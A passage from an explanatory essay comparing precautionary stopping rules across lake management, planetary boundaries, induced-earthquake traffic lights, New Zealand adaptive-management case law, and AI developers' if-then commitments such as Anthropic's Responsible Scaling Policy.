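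Even the better statistic leaves a lot of doubt if blooms are uncommon. Suppose a lake is heading for a bloom in one monitoring period out of ten. If an alarm is 2.5 times as likely before a bloom as at other times, the probability of a bloom after an alarm is about 22 per cent. If it is 8.3 times as likely, the probability is about 48 per cent. Stopping may still be sensible if a false alarm interrupts fertilising for a few weeks, but a fishing company would probably object to losing half a season on those odds.

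Evidence is mixed on whether comparing different parts of a lake gives early warning. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, found warnings in the spatial pattern of algae before a bloom and none in an unfertilised lake, but Buelo and colleagues found little or no warning in spatial patterns.

The results are worse outside experiments. Researchers who analysed plankton records from lakes around the world found few shifts of the kind the theory describes, and most indicators predicted change no better than chance. Another team modelled 24,452 lakes in the United States over 34 years. Climate affected the amount of algae in about a third of them, and only 13 per cent of those had the potential for a lasting shift. This is discouraging because, as *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) explains, shallow lakes are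 where theory gives the strongest reason to expect the signals to work.

Some recent comparisons of early warning signals don't address how often a signal rises when no shift is coming, which a manager would want to know. Robinson and Donovan (2025), in *Assessing and comparing early warning signal performance in spatially-structured systems*, use the strength of a signal's upward trend as their main proxy for performance, but a strong trend before a shift does not by itself show how often false alarms occur.

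Managers could use a simpler alarm based on the state of the lake. *Measuring resilience and stability with dissolved oxygen and pH data* (2025) covers five years of whole-lake experiments. When algae increased, oxygen saturation rose above 120 per cent and pH often exceeded 9. These readings are easier to interpret than a change in variance, but they show that algae are already growing, so managers have less time to respond.

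### Safe operating spaces

Managers who can't count on a warning have good reason to stay well away from the threshold. In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues applied this idea to the whole planet. They proposed a safe operating space, the range of conditions within which a system is judged unlikely to shift into a harmful state, and defined it by nine planetary boundaries for processes such as climate change and the loss of forests.

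Steffen and colleagues (2015) updated the framework in *Planetary boundaries*. For each process, scientists choose a measurable variable and estimate its zone of uncertainty, the range in which a threshold or a serious increase in risk may lie. They place the boundary at the cautious end of the zone. For carbon dioxide in the air, the zone runs from 350 to 450 parts per million, so the boundary is 350. As with the whaling commission's catch limits, better evidence could justify a looser boundary.

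PIK and Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) counts seven of the nine boundaries as breached. PBScience's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) listed the ozone layer and the load of fine particles in the air as the two still within the safe range. Steffen and colleagues counted four breaches in 2015, but part of the increase since then comes from better measurement, because scientists had not yet quantified all nine processes at that time.

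Crossing a boundary uses up some of the buffer but does not mean that a collapse has begun, because the boundary is at the cautious end of the zone and the planet may still be some distance from any threshold. CCAMLR can close the krill fishery when the catch reaches the trigger, and the Peter Lake team could stop adding phosphorus overnight, but nobody has similar power over the world's carbon emissions or fertiliser use. A planetary boundary is a scientific judgement about where a hard limit should be, and governments would have to turn it into one. They did something close to that for the ozone layer, with a treaty that phased out the chemicals responsible, and the ozone boundary is one of the two that remain uncrossed.

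Scheffer, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Creating a safe operating space for iconic ecosystems*, apply the idea to particular places such as lakes and coral reefs, where someone often does have authority over part of the problem. They point out that the safe level of one pressure depends on the others. In lakes, for example, cutting nutrient concentrations by one-third may offset the effect of 1°C of warming on the risk that cyanobacteria (the algae-like bacteria behind many toxic blooms) will dominate.

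Suppose a lake is safe with up to 60 micrograms of phosphorus per litre, and the regulator sets the limit at 50 to leave a buffer. After 1°C of warming, the safe level falls to 40, so a lake that complies with the limit may now be in danger. The regulator cannot stop the warming but can lower the limit. Fixed limits therefore need regular review, even if the original calculation was correct and everyone has obeyed the limit.

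### How steadying a system can shrink its safe space

Within a safe operating space, managers usually prefer a steady system to a variable one, because farmers, fishers and water companies can plan around steady conditions. Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015), in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, tested whether reducing variation is safe. They simulated a polluted lake, a harvested fish population and a cattle range, and compared each with and without managers who tried to reduce fluctuations over a few years.

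They modelled the lake on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. It stays clear while the average phosphorus supply is below 1.47 grams per square metre a year. Between 1.47 and 1.84, phosphorus cycles between the sediment and the water, and above 1.84 the lake settles into a murky state with algal blooms. (These thresholds are higher than those of Batt and colleagues because the two models use different parameters.)

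Random shocks push the supply up and down. A sewage plant operator tries to keep the water quality steady by briefly discharging slightly more or less to counter recent shocks. This reduces fluctuations that last less than about six years but increases slower ones. As the researchers raised the average supply, the managed lake left its clear state at a lower supply than the unmanaged lake did. A limit calculated for the unmanaged lake would therefore be too high for the managed one.

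Slow fluctuations are more dangerous because phosphorus accumulates. A decade might have five years with supply one unit above average and five with supply one unit below. Ignoring what the lake flushes out, the accumulated surplus never exceeds one unit if high and low years alternate, but it reaches five if the high years come first. A lake that tips at a surplus of three would tip only in the second case, even though the supply then looks steadier from year to year because it changes only once.

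Engineers have an exact version of this trade-off for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. Under Bode's law, control cannot change the logarithm of the variance summed over fluctuations of every speed. If the variance starts out the same at every speed and a manager halves it for the faster half of the range, it has to double, on average, for the slower half. The overall variance then rises by at least 25 per cent. No equally complete theory exists for lakes and fisheries, which are not linear, so Carpenter, Brock and colleagues rely on simulations.

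The fish model is relevant to the many harvest rules that limit how much quotas can change each year. When simulated managers adjusted the catch to keep it steady, the population collapsed at a lower fishing pressure. Steadying the catch also raised the average harvest slightly, so this test does not isolate the effect of variance. In a second version, the managers smoothed the environmental shocks without changing the fishing rule, and the population again collapsed at a lower fishing pressure.

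Suppressing a system's variance can also prevent managers from seeing the rise in variance that would warn them the system is losing resilience. They learn less, too, about how the system behaves under different conditions, as with cautious krill catches. Carpenter, Brock and colleagues therefore recommend that managers tolerate variation within the thresholds.

The finding is compatible with hard limits and wide buffers. Cutting the average supply to the model lake from 1.4 to 1.0 takes the lake further from the threshold, while smoothing the supply at 1.4 leaves it close to the threshold and makes the slow swings larger. The result applies when a system has a threshold, pressure builds up over time, and managers suppress short fluctuations without reducing the average pressure. The authors acknowledge that they tested a limited family of models. *Should I stay or should I go* found a similar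 trade-off in a model of human foragers who move between habitats, which is some evidence that the result extends beyond the first paper's three cases.

The advice is different where a single peak does the damage. If a factory discharges a poison that kills fish above a certain concentration, a steady discharge is safer than a variable one with the same average, because one day of high discharge can exceed that concentration. Managers need to know whether the harm comes from peaks or from accumulation before they decide how much variation to allow.

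## Traffic-light rules for man-made earthquakes

The algae in Peter Lake declined soon after the researchers stopped adding fertiliser. Engineers who pump fluid into deep rock can also stop at once, but the earthquakes they cause sometimes go on growing afterwards. They pump to open cracks, either to release gas from shale (fracking) or to let water circulate through hot rock and carry heat to the surface (an enhanced geothermal system). Small earthquakes are an expected part of the work, and regulators usually manage the risk of larger ones with a traffic-light protocol:

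- On green, the operator pumps as planned.
- On amber, the operator continues with caution, often at a lower rate or pressure.
- On red, the operator stops.

Verdon and Bommer (2020), in *Green, yellow, red, or out of the blue*, trace traffic-light rules to a geothermal project at Berlín in El Salvador. They recommend basing the lights on magnitude because seismologists can calculate it quickly, even if one instrument fails. Each one-unit increase in magnitude means about ten times as much ground movement and 32 times as much energy. Red-light thresholds have ranged from magnitude 0.5 in the United Kingdom to 4.0 around Fox Creek in Alberta.

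The red light is a trigger for stopping the pumps, while the limit is the earthquake the regulator wants to avoid. Verdon and Bommer note that many schemes never state this limit. A red light set at the limit will work only if earthquakes grow gradually and stop growing when the pumps stop.

### Why earthquakes can grow after pumping stops

Friction holds the two sides of a fault together. Injecting fluid raises the pressure in the rock's pores and brings a fault closer to slipping, as *The role of subsurface geomechanics in the green energy transition* explains. When the pumps stop, pressure is highest near the well and continues to spread outwards. The pressure can therefore keep rising at a distant fault while it falls at the well, and if that fault is larger, the earthquake may be larger too. The earthquakes should end only once the pressure has dissipated, according to *Earthquake hazard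 and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity*. Fractures that close after injection ends may also set off earthquakes, as the computer model in *Post-injection normal closure of fractures as a mechanism for induced seismicity* (2017) illustrates.

Verdon and Bommer examined 35 cases of earthquakes caused by fracking. In nine of them, the largest earthquake came after pumping ended. The biggest increase in magnitude was 1.6 units, and the longest delay was 23 days. The true share is probably lower, because researchers tend to publish studies of the wells that cause trouble. At Berlín, too, a magnitude 4.4 earthquake followed the end of pumping. The shaking exceeded the project's red-light level, but nobody reported damage.

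### Basel, 2006

Engineers began pumping water into a five-kilometre well under the Swiss city of Basel on 2 December 2006. Their traffic-light protocol had four levels instead of three. On 8 December, an earthquake of about magnitude 2.6 exceeded the limit for continued pumping. The operator reduced the flow, then stopped it at 11:33 (*Static behaviour of induced seismicity*, 2015). A few hours later, a magnitude 3.4 earthquake shook the city, moving the ground roughly six times as much as the earlier one.

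The operator had broadly followed the rule, so the problem was mainly the threshold. *Validating induced seismicity forecast models* (2016) points out that experts had set such thresholds largely by judgement, and that the early earthquakes at Basel already suggested people would feel later ones.

The operator vented the well to lower the pressure, but tremors continued into 2007. The public prosecutor investigated whether the company had broken the law. The canton had put in 32 million of the 80 million francs budgeted, according to Swissinfo's *Geothermal project shakes Basel again*. Work never resumed, and the project was over by the end of 2009.

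### Pohang, 2017

The geothermal project at Pohang in South Korea set its red light at magnitude 2.0. In April 2017, a magnitude 3.2 earthquake exceeded that limit. The operators paused for some months, then injected more water in August and September. On 15 November, about two months after the last injection, a magnitude 5.5 earthquake struck the city. According to *Managing Induced Seismicity Risks From Enhanced Geothermal Systems* (Zhou, Lanza and colleagues, 2024), the earthquake killed one person, put dozens in hospital and damaged 57,000 structures. The paper puts the direct damage at more than $75 million and the wider economic cost at about $300 million.

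The operators broke the rule if a red light means that the project must end, but if it means only a pause, they followed the rule and it was too weak. Verdon and Bommer suggest that a fault may remain easy to disturb long after injection has activated it, so that magnitudes resume at the level they had already reached. A wait of several months may therefore not make the site safe again. The threshold was far below the magnitude of the final earthquake. Ending the project in April would have avoided the last two months of injection, but it might not have prevented the earthquake, because the fault was already active.

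Pohang also casts doubt on limiting earthquake size by limiting the volume of water injected. The geophysicist William Ellsworth told Stanford News (2019) that many projects had relied on this approach, but that a runaway earthquake always has to be considered. Injection may add only a little to the stress already on a fault, in which case the energy released depends mostly on the fault. *Operational and geological controls of coupled poroelastic stressing and pore-pressure accumulation* notes that nobody had found the Pohang fault before pumping began.

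In 2019, after investigators linked the Pohang earthquake to a geothermal plant, the South Korean government permanently ended the project and promised to restore the site (Cha, *Researchers find geothermal power plant as a cause of Pohang earthquake*).

### Preston New Road, 2019

The British red light of 0.5 was the lowest that Verdon and Bommer found for fracking, but it also required the least of the operator. The operator had to stop for 18 hours, lower the pressure in the well and keep monitoring. Pumping could then resume if the regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority, was satisfied that events remained within the agreed plan.

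The energy company Cuadrilla began fracking its second well at Preston New Road in Lancashire on 15 August 2019. A magnitude 1.6 earthquake occurred on the evening of 21 August, after the day's pumping had ended. Cuadrilla's *Statement on Micro Seismicity* (2019) compared the ground movement to a large bag of shopping dropping to the floor. The company waited the required 18 hours and resumed pumping on 23 August. A neighbour told DrillOrDrop (2019), a news site that covers the industry, that local people were surprised to see fracking resume so soon.

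An earthquake of magnitude 2.1 followed late on 24 August and one of magnitude 2.9 on the morning of 26 August, both while the pumps were off. The second earthquake came more than 72 hours after the final stage of pumping, according to *Red-light thresholds for induced seismicity in the UK* (Schultz, Baptie and colleagues, 2023). The British Geological Survey rated its intensity as "slightly damaging" in *Induced seismicity update at Preston New Road, Lancashire* (2019).

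Cuadrilla had followed the rule, and the red light was set 2.4 magnitude units below the largest earthquake. The weak point was what the rule required after a red light. Schultz and colleagues argue that the British red light was really an amber one, because it did not end the operation. A lower threshold would have made little difference, since the company had already passed the existing one and was free to restart.

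The Oil and Gas Authority suspended fracking at the site after the magnitude 2.9 earthquake and asked Cuadrilla for more data. By 30 September the company was removing its fracking equipment, according to the authority's *Hydraulic fracturing at Preston New Road* (2019). Cuadrilla had completed seven of 47 planned stages. On 2 November the British government imposed a moratorium on fracking.

### Helsinki, 2018

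Before the Helsinki project, there was little evidence that traffic-light rules worked. *A risk-mitigation approach to the management of induced seismicity*, a 2015 paper, found no case in which they had limited the impact of earthquakes during a real operation.

The energy company St1 pumped 18,160 cubic metres of water into a well in the Helsinki suburbs between 4 June and 22 July 2018. The threshold for an amber light was magnitude 1.2, and the threshold for a red light was 2.1 on the local scale, or about 2.0 on the scale the scientists used in their results. The team analysed the earthquakes almost as they happened and adjusted the pumping rate, pressure and schedule, with several breaks of a few days. It detected 43,882 earthquakes, all below magnitude 1.9, according to *Complexity of the fracture network development during stimulation*.

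St1 followed the rule and never reached the red light, so it never had to halt and risk larger earthquakes afterward. The project therefore did not test whether the red light was low enough. The designers had based the red light on the ground movement at which cosmetic damage begins, which left little margin for a larger earthquake after a halt. Most of the protection came from adjustments the team made well before the red light.

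It is hard to say how much those adjustments limited the earthquakes, because the rock under Helsinki might have produced only small ones anyway. Grzegorz Kwiatek, one of the scientists, cautioned in *Improved risk management for geothermal systems* (2019) that the numbers could not be applied directly to other geological settings, although the method might be useful elsewhere.

The authorities allowed the project to continue, and St1 completed a second well. St1 later halted the work because too little water flowed between the wells to make a heating plant viable. *Research application of the St1 superdeep boreholes in Espoo, southern Finland* attributes the failure to rock that let too little water through even after the pumping, and there is no sign that the earthquake limit caused it.

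### How far below the limit to stop

Earthquakes usually become about ten times rarer with each added unit of magnitude. Verdon and Bommer cite a 2020 calculation by Schultz and others that uses this pattern and assumes that a fifth of the earthquakes occur after pumping stops. Under these assumptions, the largest later earthquake has a 90 per cent chance of being less than one unit above the red-light magnitude, a 99 per cent chance of being less than two units above it, and a 99.9 per cent chance of being less than three.

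Suppose a regulator wants to avoid a magnitude 3 earthquake. The table shows the risk that remains after a halt, for one well and for 50 similar wells that each reach the red light independently.

| Red light | Chance of magnitude 3 or more after a halt | Chance of at least one in 50 wells |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 99% |
| 1 | 1% | 39% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 5% |

A buffer that seems more than large enough for one well may therefore be too small for an industry. The field data fit the calculation fairly well. In three of Verdon and Bommer's 35 cases (9 per cent), magnitudes rose by more than one unit after pumping stopped. They did not rise by more than two units in any of the 35 cases.

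Earthquakes can also jump in size while the pumps are running. In four cases the jump was more than two magnitude units, and in two others nobody detected any smaller earthquakes first, though better instruments might have. Verdon and Bommer conclude that it is reasonable to set the red light 2 to 2.5 units below the magnitude to avoid. The calculation also assumes that later earthquakes follow the same pattern as earlier ones, which may not hold if the pressure reaches a large fault that is already close to slipping.

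If the threshold is low, a company may have to stop so often for tremors nobody feels that it never finds out whether its well can produce gas. DrillOrDrop's *Cuadrilla's fracking data released* (2019) reports that at its first well at Preston New Road, in 2018, Cuadrilla stopped pumping early four times because earthquakes exceeded the limit, and fully fracked only two of 41 planned stages. The regulator said that thousands of similar small earthquakes occur naturally in Britain each year and that only specialist equipment can detect them.

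Schultz and colleagues partly support this complaint. They estimate that if operations had ended for good at the British red light of 0.5, the earthquakes that followed would have been felt only weakly, in tens of homes. They recommend red lights between 1.2 and 2.5, lower where more people live nearby, but an operator who reaches one would have to stop permanently.

The complaint is weaker for earthquakes, because small ones can reveal a good deal about the rock, whereas small krill catches reveal little about the effect of large ones. At Pohang, small earthquakes traced the fault that nobody had found beforehand. At Cuadrilla's first well, only 41 per cent of the earthquakes occurred during pumping, compared with about 86 per cent typically. That was a sign, months before work began on the second well, that this rock was prone to earthquakes after pumping stopped, but the second well still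 operated under the same 18-hour rule.

### Rules that update the stopping point

An adaptive traffic light uses such information while the work is under way. Mignan, Broccardo and colleagues (2017), in *Induced seismicity closed-form traffic light system for actuarial decision-making*, proposed fixing an acceptable level of risk and letting the stopping magnitude change with the data. In their model, the rate of earthquakes is proportional to the flow of water during pumping and dies away gradually afterwards. *Autonomous decision-making against induced seismicity in deep fluid injections* (2018) gives the equations, which imply a simple formula for what will happen if the operator stops now:

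expected later earthquakes = current daily rate × decay time in days

The decay time is how long the earthquake rate takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value. Suppose two wells each have ten earthquakes a day of magnitude 1 or more when their operators stop. If each added unit of magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer, the rate for magnitude 3 or more is 0.1 a day. If the first well has a decay time of one day, it will have an average of 0.1 such earthquakes after stopping, so the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent. If the second has a decay time of three days, the chance is about 26 per cent. An operator who wants to keep the risk the same has to stop much sooner at the second well, even if both have had the same earthquakes so far.

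Schultz and colleagues tried a simpler version on the Preston New Road data. Their fixed red light was about magnitude 1.7, just above the magnitude 1.6 earthquake of 21 August, so it would not have stopped the work before the final stage. When they lowered the red light to reflect the large share of late earthquakes, the 21 August earthquake would have ended the operation five days before the magnitude 2.9 earthquake. The updated rule would not have stopped work at the first well, where no earthquake exceeded magnitude 1.6. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew the outcome when they tested the rule, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how well measurements from one stage apply to the next.

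Forecasts are also weakest when a large earthquake comes early. Verdon and Bommer tested a method from the mining industry that uses earlier jumps in the record magnitude to predict the size of the next record earthquake. It performed well in most cases. In two cases there had been too few earthquakes for it to forecast anything, and near Red Deer in Alberta it badly underestimated a jump to magnitude 4.2. A fixed red light would not necessarily have done better, but a regulator who relies on forecasts still needs a rule for wells that don't yet have enough data.

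More recent work has begun to use forecasts to plan pumping as well as to stop it. *Forecasting fluid-injection induced seismicity to choose the best injection strategy* (2024) uses them to choose a pumping plan that is both safe and efficient. However, adaptive rules are not yet an established replacement for fixed ones. The Clean Air Task Force's *Induced Seismicity Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for further research to improve their accuracy. It also recommends that governments legally require earthquake protocols, such as the existing American and Swiss guides, for all new types of geothermal project.

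## When courts allow learning by doing: the New Zealand salmon farm case

The British fracking rule was based on the assumption that an 18-hour pause would be long enough, but at Preston New Road it was not. New Zealand's courts expect a company to justify such assumptions before it starts. The leading case is *Sustain Our Sounds Incorporated v The New Zealand King Salmon Company Limited* (2014), in which the Supreme Court explained when a project with uncertain effects may go ahead on the promise that it will be adjusted later.

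### Nine farms and a gap in the modelling

The Marlborough Sounds are drowned river valleys at the top of the South Island. In 2011 New Zealand King Salmon applied to build nine farms there. The regional plan prohibited marine farming at eight of the sites, so the company needed changes to the plan as well as a permit for each farm. A board of inquiry considered both together.

The main worry was nitrogen, which salmon release in their waste. It feeds microscopic algae, some of which can kill fish and contaminate shellfish. The water in the Sounds is low to moderate in nutrients, and the board said a change to a nutrient-rich state would be "an ecological disaster". All but one of the experts thought such a change was unlikely, although they saw a risk of smaller changes in side bays near the farms.

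The experts also agreed that there was too little data on the existing state of the water. The company had modelled the effect on water quality only at the farms' initial feed levels, with some extra for summer, although it was asking for permission to nearly double those levels. Its expert explained that the farms might never reach the maximum and that the company intended to manage them adaptively. The board was "somewhat astounded" and called the omission a "fundamental failing".

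In 2013 it approved four farms and refused the other five, partly because it doubted that the water could absorb so much nitrogen. The campaign group Sustain Our Sounds appealed. Another group appealed separately and got one of the four sites ruled out, which left Waitata, Richmond and Ngamahau.

### A feed ceiling reached in steps

The Waitata farm could begin with 3,000 tonnes of feed a year and rise by up to 1,000 tonnes at a time to a ceiling of 6,000. Before each increase, it had to operate at its current maximum for at least three years and meet its environmental standards, so reaching the ceiling would take at least nine years. The Richmond farm could go from 1,500 to 4,000 tonnes in steps of 500, which would take at least 15 years at the same pace.

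The company could not put any structure in the water until it had paid for one to two years of baseline monitoring and the local council had approved the results. After that, an independent person would report on each farm every year, a panel of experts would review the report, and the council would decide whether to allow more feed. If seabed conditions breached the standards, the company had to cut the feed or, in serious cases, remove fish. If water quality breached the standards, scientists would first look for the cause, but the board required faster action for a large breach.

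The board did not yet set numerical triggers for water quality. Nutrient levels in the Sounds vary so much naturally that the company's expert wanted three years of monitoring before anyone chose a number. The board instead set objectives in words, such as avoiding a significant shift towards a nutrient-rich state, and required action to begin well before the disaster it had described.

The feed ceiling is close to a hard limit. A farm may exceed its maximum by up to 15 per cent in one year, but its average over any three years must stay within the maximum. The steps below the ceiling are fairly large. The first increase at Waitata would add a third to the feed, so it is more likely to produce a measurable effect than the krill fleet's catch of 1 per cent of the stock. But monitors would still have to separate that effect from natural variation and from the nitrogen that rivers carry off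 farmland.

The company then built the farms. In the summer of 2022, unusually warm water killed large numbers of its salmon in the Sounds, and the company decided to leave some of its sites in Pelorus Sound empty. Heat caused those losses, so they are not evidence about whether the nutrient triggers work. The board had noted that climate change might affect the Sounds but lacked the information to say how.

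### The court's test

Sustain Our Sounds argued that the board could not lawfully approve farms whose effects it was unable to assess. King Salmon replied that this would stop anyone from doing anything without near-perfect scientific knowledge. The Supreme Court did not fully accept either position.

It held that there must first be an "adequate evidential foundation" for adaptive management. The evidence has to give reasonable assurance that the approach will reduce the uncertainty sufficiently and manage whatever risk remains. Without that evidence, adaptive management is not an option at all. With it, the decision-maker weighs the gravity of the possible harm, the importance of the activity, the degree of uncertainty, and how far adaptive management would reduce both risk and uncertainty. The court called this last factor the vital part of the test, and in the salmon case it used four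 requirements to assess it:

- there will be good baseline information about the environment;
- the conditions provide for effective monitoring, using appropriate indicators;
- thresholds trigger remedial action before the effects become overly damaging;
- people can remedy the effects before they become irreversible.

The court said it would normally expect enough baseline information before adaptive management began. It allowed the company to collect the data later because the company could not build until the council had approved the data, and because the modelling at the initial feed levels had been conservative. The model left out the natural processes that remove nitrogen, so it probably overestimated the increase. The two farms approved in the Waitata Reach also had a combined ceiling of 10,000 tonnes of feed, less than the 12,000 tonnes the company had proposed as the starting level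 for five farms there. The court acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect because the feed would be concentrated in two places.

On monitoring and thresholds, the court relied on the expert panel, the council's power to refuse more feed, and the company's duty to cut feed or remove fish. It dismissed the appeal, but it was deciding only whether the board had made an error of law. When Sustain Our Sounds doubted that the monitoring and remedies would work in practice, the court answered that the board was entitled to assume people would carry them out properly. So the judgment is authority for the legal test, but it is much weaker evidence that the farms are safe.

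### What a company has to show in advance

A ceiling of 6,000 tonnes determines when a farm must stop adding feed, but it doesn't ensure that anyone would notice damage below that level or that the water would recover. Under the court's test, the company must provide evidence of both before it gets permission. The Pohang project would probably have failed the fourth requirement, because stopping the pumps could not have restored the fault to its earlier state. An AI company that promises to pause faces the same question of what harm it could still repair by pausing.

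The amount of evidence needed depends on what could go wrong. For example, the court said that even a small remaining risk of wiping out an endangered species may rule out adaptive management, while a larger risk of less serious harm may not. The court did not suggest multiplying the harm by its probability and comparing the result with the expected profit.

Australian courts had already treated granting permission in steps as a form of precaution. *Telstra Corporation v Hornsby Shire Council* (2006) concerned a mobile phone base station that residents feared would harm their health. Brian Preston, the chief judge of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court, said that the more serious and uncertain a threat is, the more precaution it requires. He recommended keeping a margin for error, for example by letting a development expand only as the uncertainty shrinks. The feed limits at Waitata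 follow this pattern closely. In the Telstra case itself, he found no threat serious enough to call for precaution, so he did not have to design any steps.

The main difference is that the New Zealand court required the evidence before adaptive management could begin. On Preston's sliding scale, a regulator might respond to great uncertainty by making the first step very small. A New Zealand regulator must also have reason to think that the small step will be informative and its effects reversible. Preston moved in this direction in a 2010 case about a limestone quarry, where he wrote that adaptive management is not a "suck it and see" approach and that it requires a fixed goal and monitoring good enough to give statistical confidence in the result. The New Zealand judges quoted him with approval.

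### Seabed mining, where the law restricts adjustment

New Zealand's Parliament has barred regulators from using adaptive management in permits to discharge harmful substances into the sea between 12 and 200 nautical miles from shore. The 2012 act that covers those waters defines adaptive management to include starting on a small scale, or for a short time, so that people can monitor the effects. The feed steps at Waitata would fit that definition, but the farms are near the coast, where a different law applies.

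The restriction became important when Trans-Tasman Resources applied to mine iron sand off South Taranaki. The company planned to dig up to 50 million tonnes of seabed a year, keep about a tenth of it and return the rest to the sea floor, which would create a plume of sediment. In 2017 a committee of four split evenly and approved the project on the chair's casting vote. The High Court quashed that decision the next year. According to the CML-CMI Database, a collection of maritime law cases, the court thought the mining permit depended on adaptive management, which it considered valid and sensible in general but unavailable for discharges.

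The Supreme Court disagreed on that last point in *Trans-Tasman Resources Limited v Taranaki-Whanganui Conservation Board* (2021). It used the idea of a "consent envelope", meaning the activity and effects that a permit allows. Adaptive management is when a regulator lets an activity begin and then adjusts the envelope according to what happens, while a company that changes its methods to stay inside a fixed envelope is simply complying with its permit. So the act prohibits discharge permits whose limits change with experience, but a company may still learn how to operate within a fixed limit. Some of what this comparison calls bounded adaptive management is therefore legal even where the statute bars "adaptive management".

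The judges still ruled unanimously against the company. The act requires regulators to favour caution when information is uncertain, and the committee had very little information about seabirds and marine mammals in the area. It had ordered two years of monitoring before mining and required that there be no adverse effects on threatened species "at a population level". That condition looked strict, but an inspector could not have enforced it. Two of the judges pointed out that nobody could tell whether the death of one Hector's dolphin or of ten would break it.

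A majority also held that the regulator must refuse a discharge permit unless it is satisfied that conditions will keep the harm below a material level or repair it within a reasonable time. The majority counted that time from the start of the damage. If mining damages a patch of seabed at the start of a 35-year permit, and the patch recovers five years after mining ends, the harm has lasted 40 years. Justice Susan Glazebrook added that it was irrational not to require a bond, which is money or a guarantee a company provides upfront to cover its obligations. By the time the repairs were due, the company would have no income from the mine and might be insolvent.

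Trans-Tasman tried again under a newer law meant to speed up approvals. According to the Taranaki Regional Council's *Policy and Planning Committee Agenda* (2025), a panel may refuse a project under this law only if the harm is out of proportion to the regional or national benefits, and it must give less weight to other statutes. The panel still rejected the mine in a draft decision, according to RNZ's *Fast track panel declines Taranaki seabed mining over risk to marine life* (2026). Greenpeace, which opposes the mine, quotes the panel in *Trans-Tasman Resources rejects the Fast Track panel's findings* as calling the company's evidence "uncertain, incomplete or inadequate".

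The company could have submitted more evidence but withdrew two weeks later. It said the panel had misunderstood the project and there was no point in responding, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Seabed miners quit South Taranaki fast-track bid* (2026). The panel never made a final decision, but its draft decision suggests missing evidence can defeat a project even under a law that favours approval.

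### Evidence now or evidence later

The most serious criticism of the salmon judgment can be drawn from a later opinion by the judge who wrote it. In the mining case, Justice Glazebrook argued that conditions cannot make up for missing information if the regulator needs that information to judge the project's effects. She also thought collecting it later deprived the public of its say, because the important limits would be set after the hearing.

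Both points seem to apply to the salmon farms. King Salmon was to collect the baseline data after it had permission, and the numerical triggers would come after that. The court noted in 2014 that the board had held an eight-week hearing and received 1,221 submissions. But the submitters could not have challenged the triggers, because they had not yet been set.

The difference in evidence at the start of the two projects best explains why the courts treated them differently. King Salmon had a conservative model of the initial feed levels, which new data would test and refine, and experts broadly agreed that a disastrous change was unlikely. Trans-Tasman had so little information about some species that there was no prediction to refine. A salmon farm can also reduce its feed within days if something goes wrong, while a few extra deaths could be disastrous for a critically endangered dolphin.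 Finally, the mining case arose under a statute with a stronger duty of caution, so the 2021 judgment did not overrule the earlier one.

This answer is persuasive for the initial feed levels but weaker for the maximum, which nobody had modelled. The board said that modelling the maximum would not have prevented adaptive management, so it could have required that modelling before granting permission.

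The judgment is weakest on reversibility. One independent expert had warned that nutrient enrichment might be difficult to reverse, while an expert for the company expected the fast-flowing water to recover quickly once the farms closed. The board never said which expert it believed. The court inferred from the board's approval of the conditions that it must have thought the harm could be remedied. That inference is circular, because evidence of reversibility is supposed to justify the approval.

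Recovery also depends on someone being willing to order fish removed. The board granted permits for 35 years because a 20-year term would have cut the company's return by about a quarter, although it accepted that the effects across the Sounds were more uncertain beyond 20 years. It relied on the council to review the conditions if necessary. If the council wants fish removed in year 25, the company will already have planned its investment around another ten years of farming.

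## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the promise to pause

An AI company that makes an if-then commitment usually writes the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results itself, whereas King Salmon needed the local council's permission each time it wanted to use more feed. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first detailed policy of this kind in September 2023 and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Less than nine months later, it announced that it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research.

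### Capability, safeguard, delay

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He calls the dangerous capability that sets off a commitment a tripwire.

Karnofsky's main example of a tripwire is a model's ability to guide a person without expertise through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer may release a model with this ability only if determined users would reliably fail to get that help from it. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not even store the model. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development once there are signs that the tripwire is near.

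The design appeals to people who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. Those who think it is close can expect the policy to require strong safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away can expect it to require little more than testing until then. Nobody has to slow down until there is evidence of the dangerous capability, and engineers know in advance what they have to build.

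These commitments depend on tests of what a model can do. The most direct test would be to see whether novices could make a weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run it safely. Testers therefore begin by giving the model easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be close. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in practice. For example, testers could check whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task of equal difficulty. If it can, no practical test could show that the model is safe, and he thinks the developer should arguably assume that it has the dangerous capability.

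Karnofsky also recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once tests suggest the capability is near. He admits the tripwires are educated guesses. He looks for capabilities that could plausibly lead to tens of billions of dollars in damage and would need difficult safeguards. One of the six he proposes is the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

### Whether any government requires a halt

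At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. Each would set thresholds for intolerable risk and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The promise is voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess the most serious risks from their models and go ahead only if they find those risks acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model. The companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the European Commission can separately use its powers under the Act to have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market.

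California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It does not require anyone to halt. A company that breaks a promise in its framework can face a fine of up to $1 million, but it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

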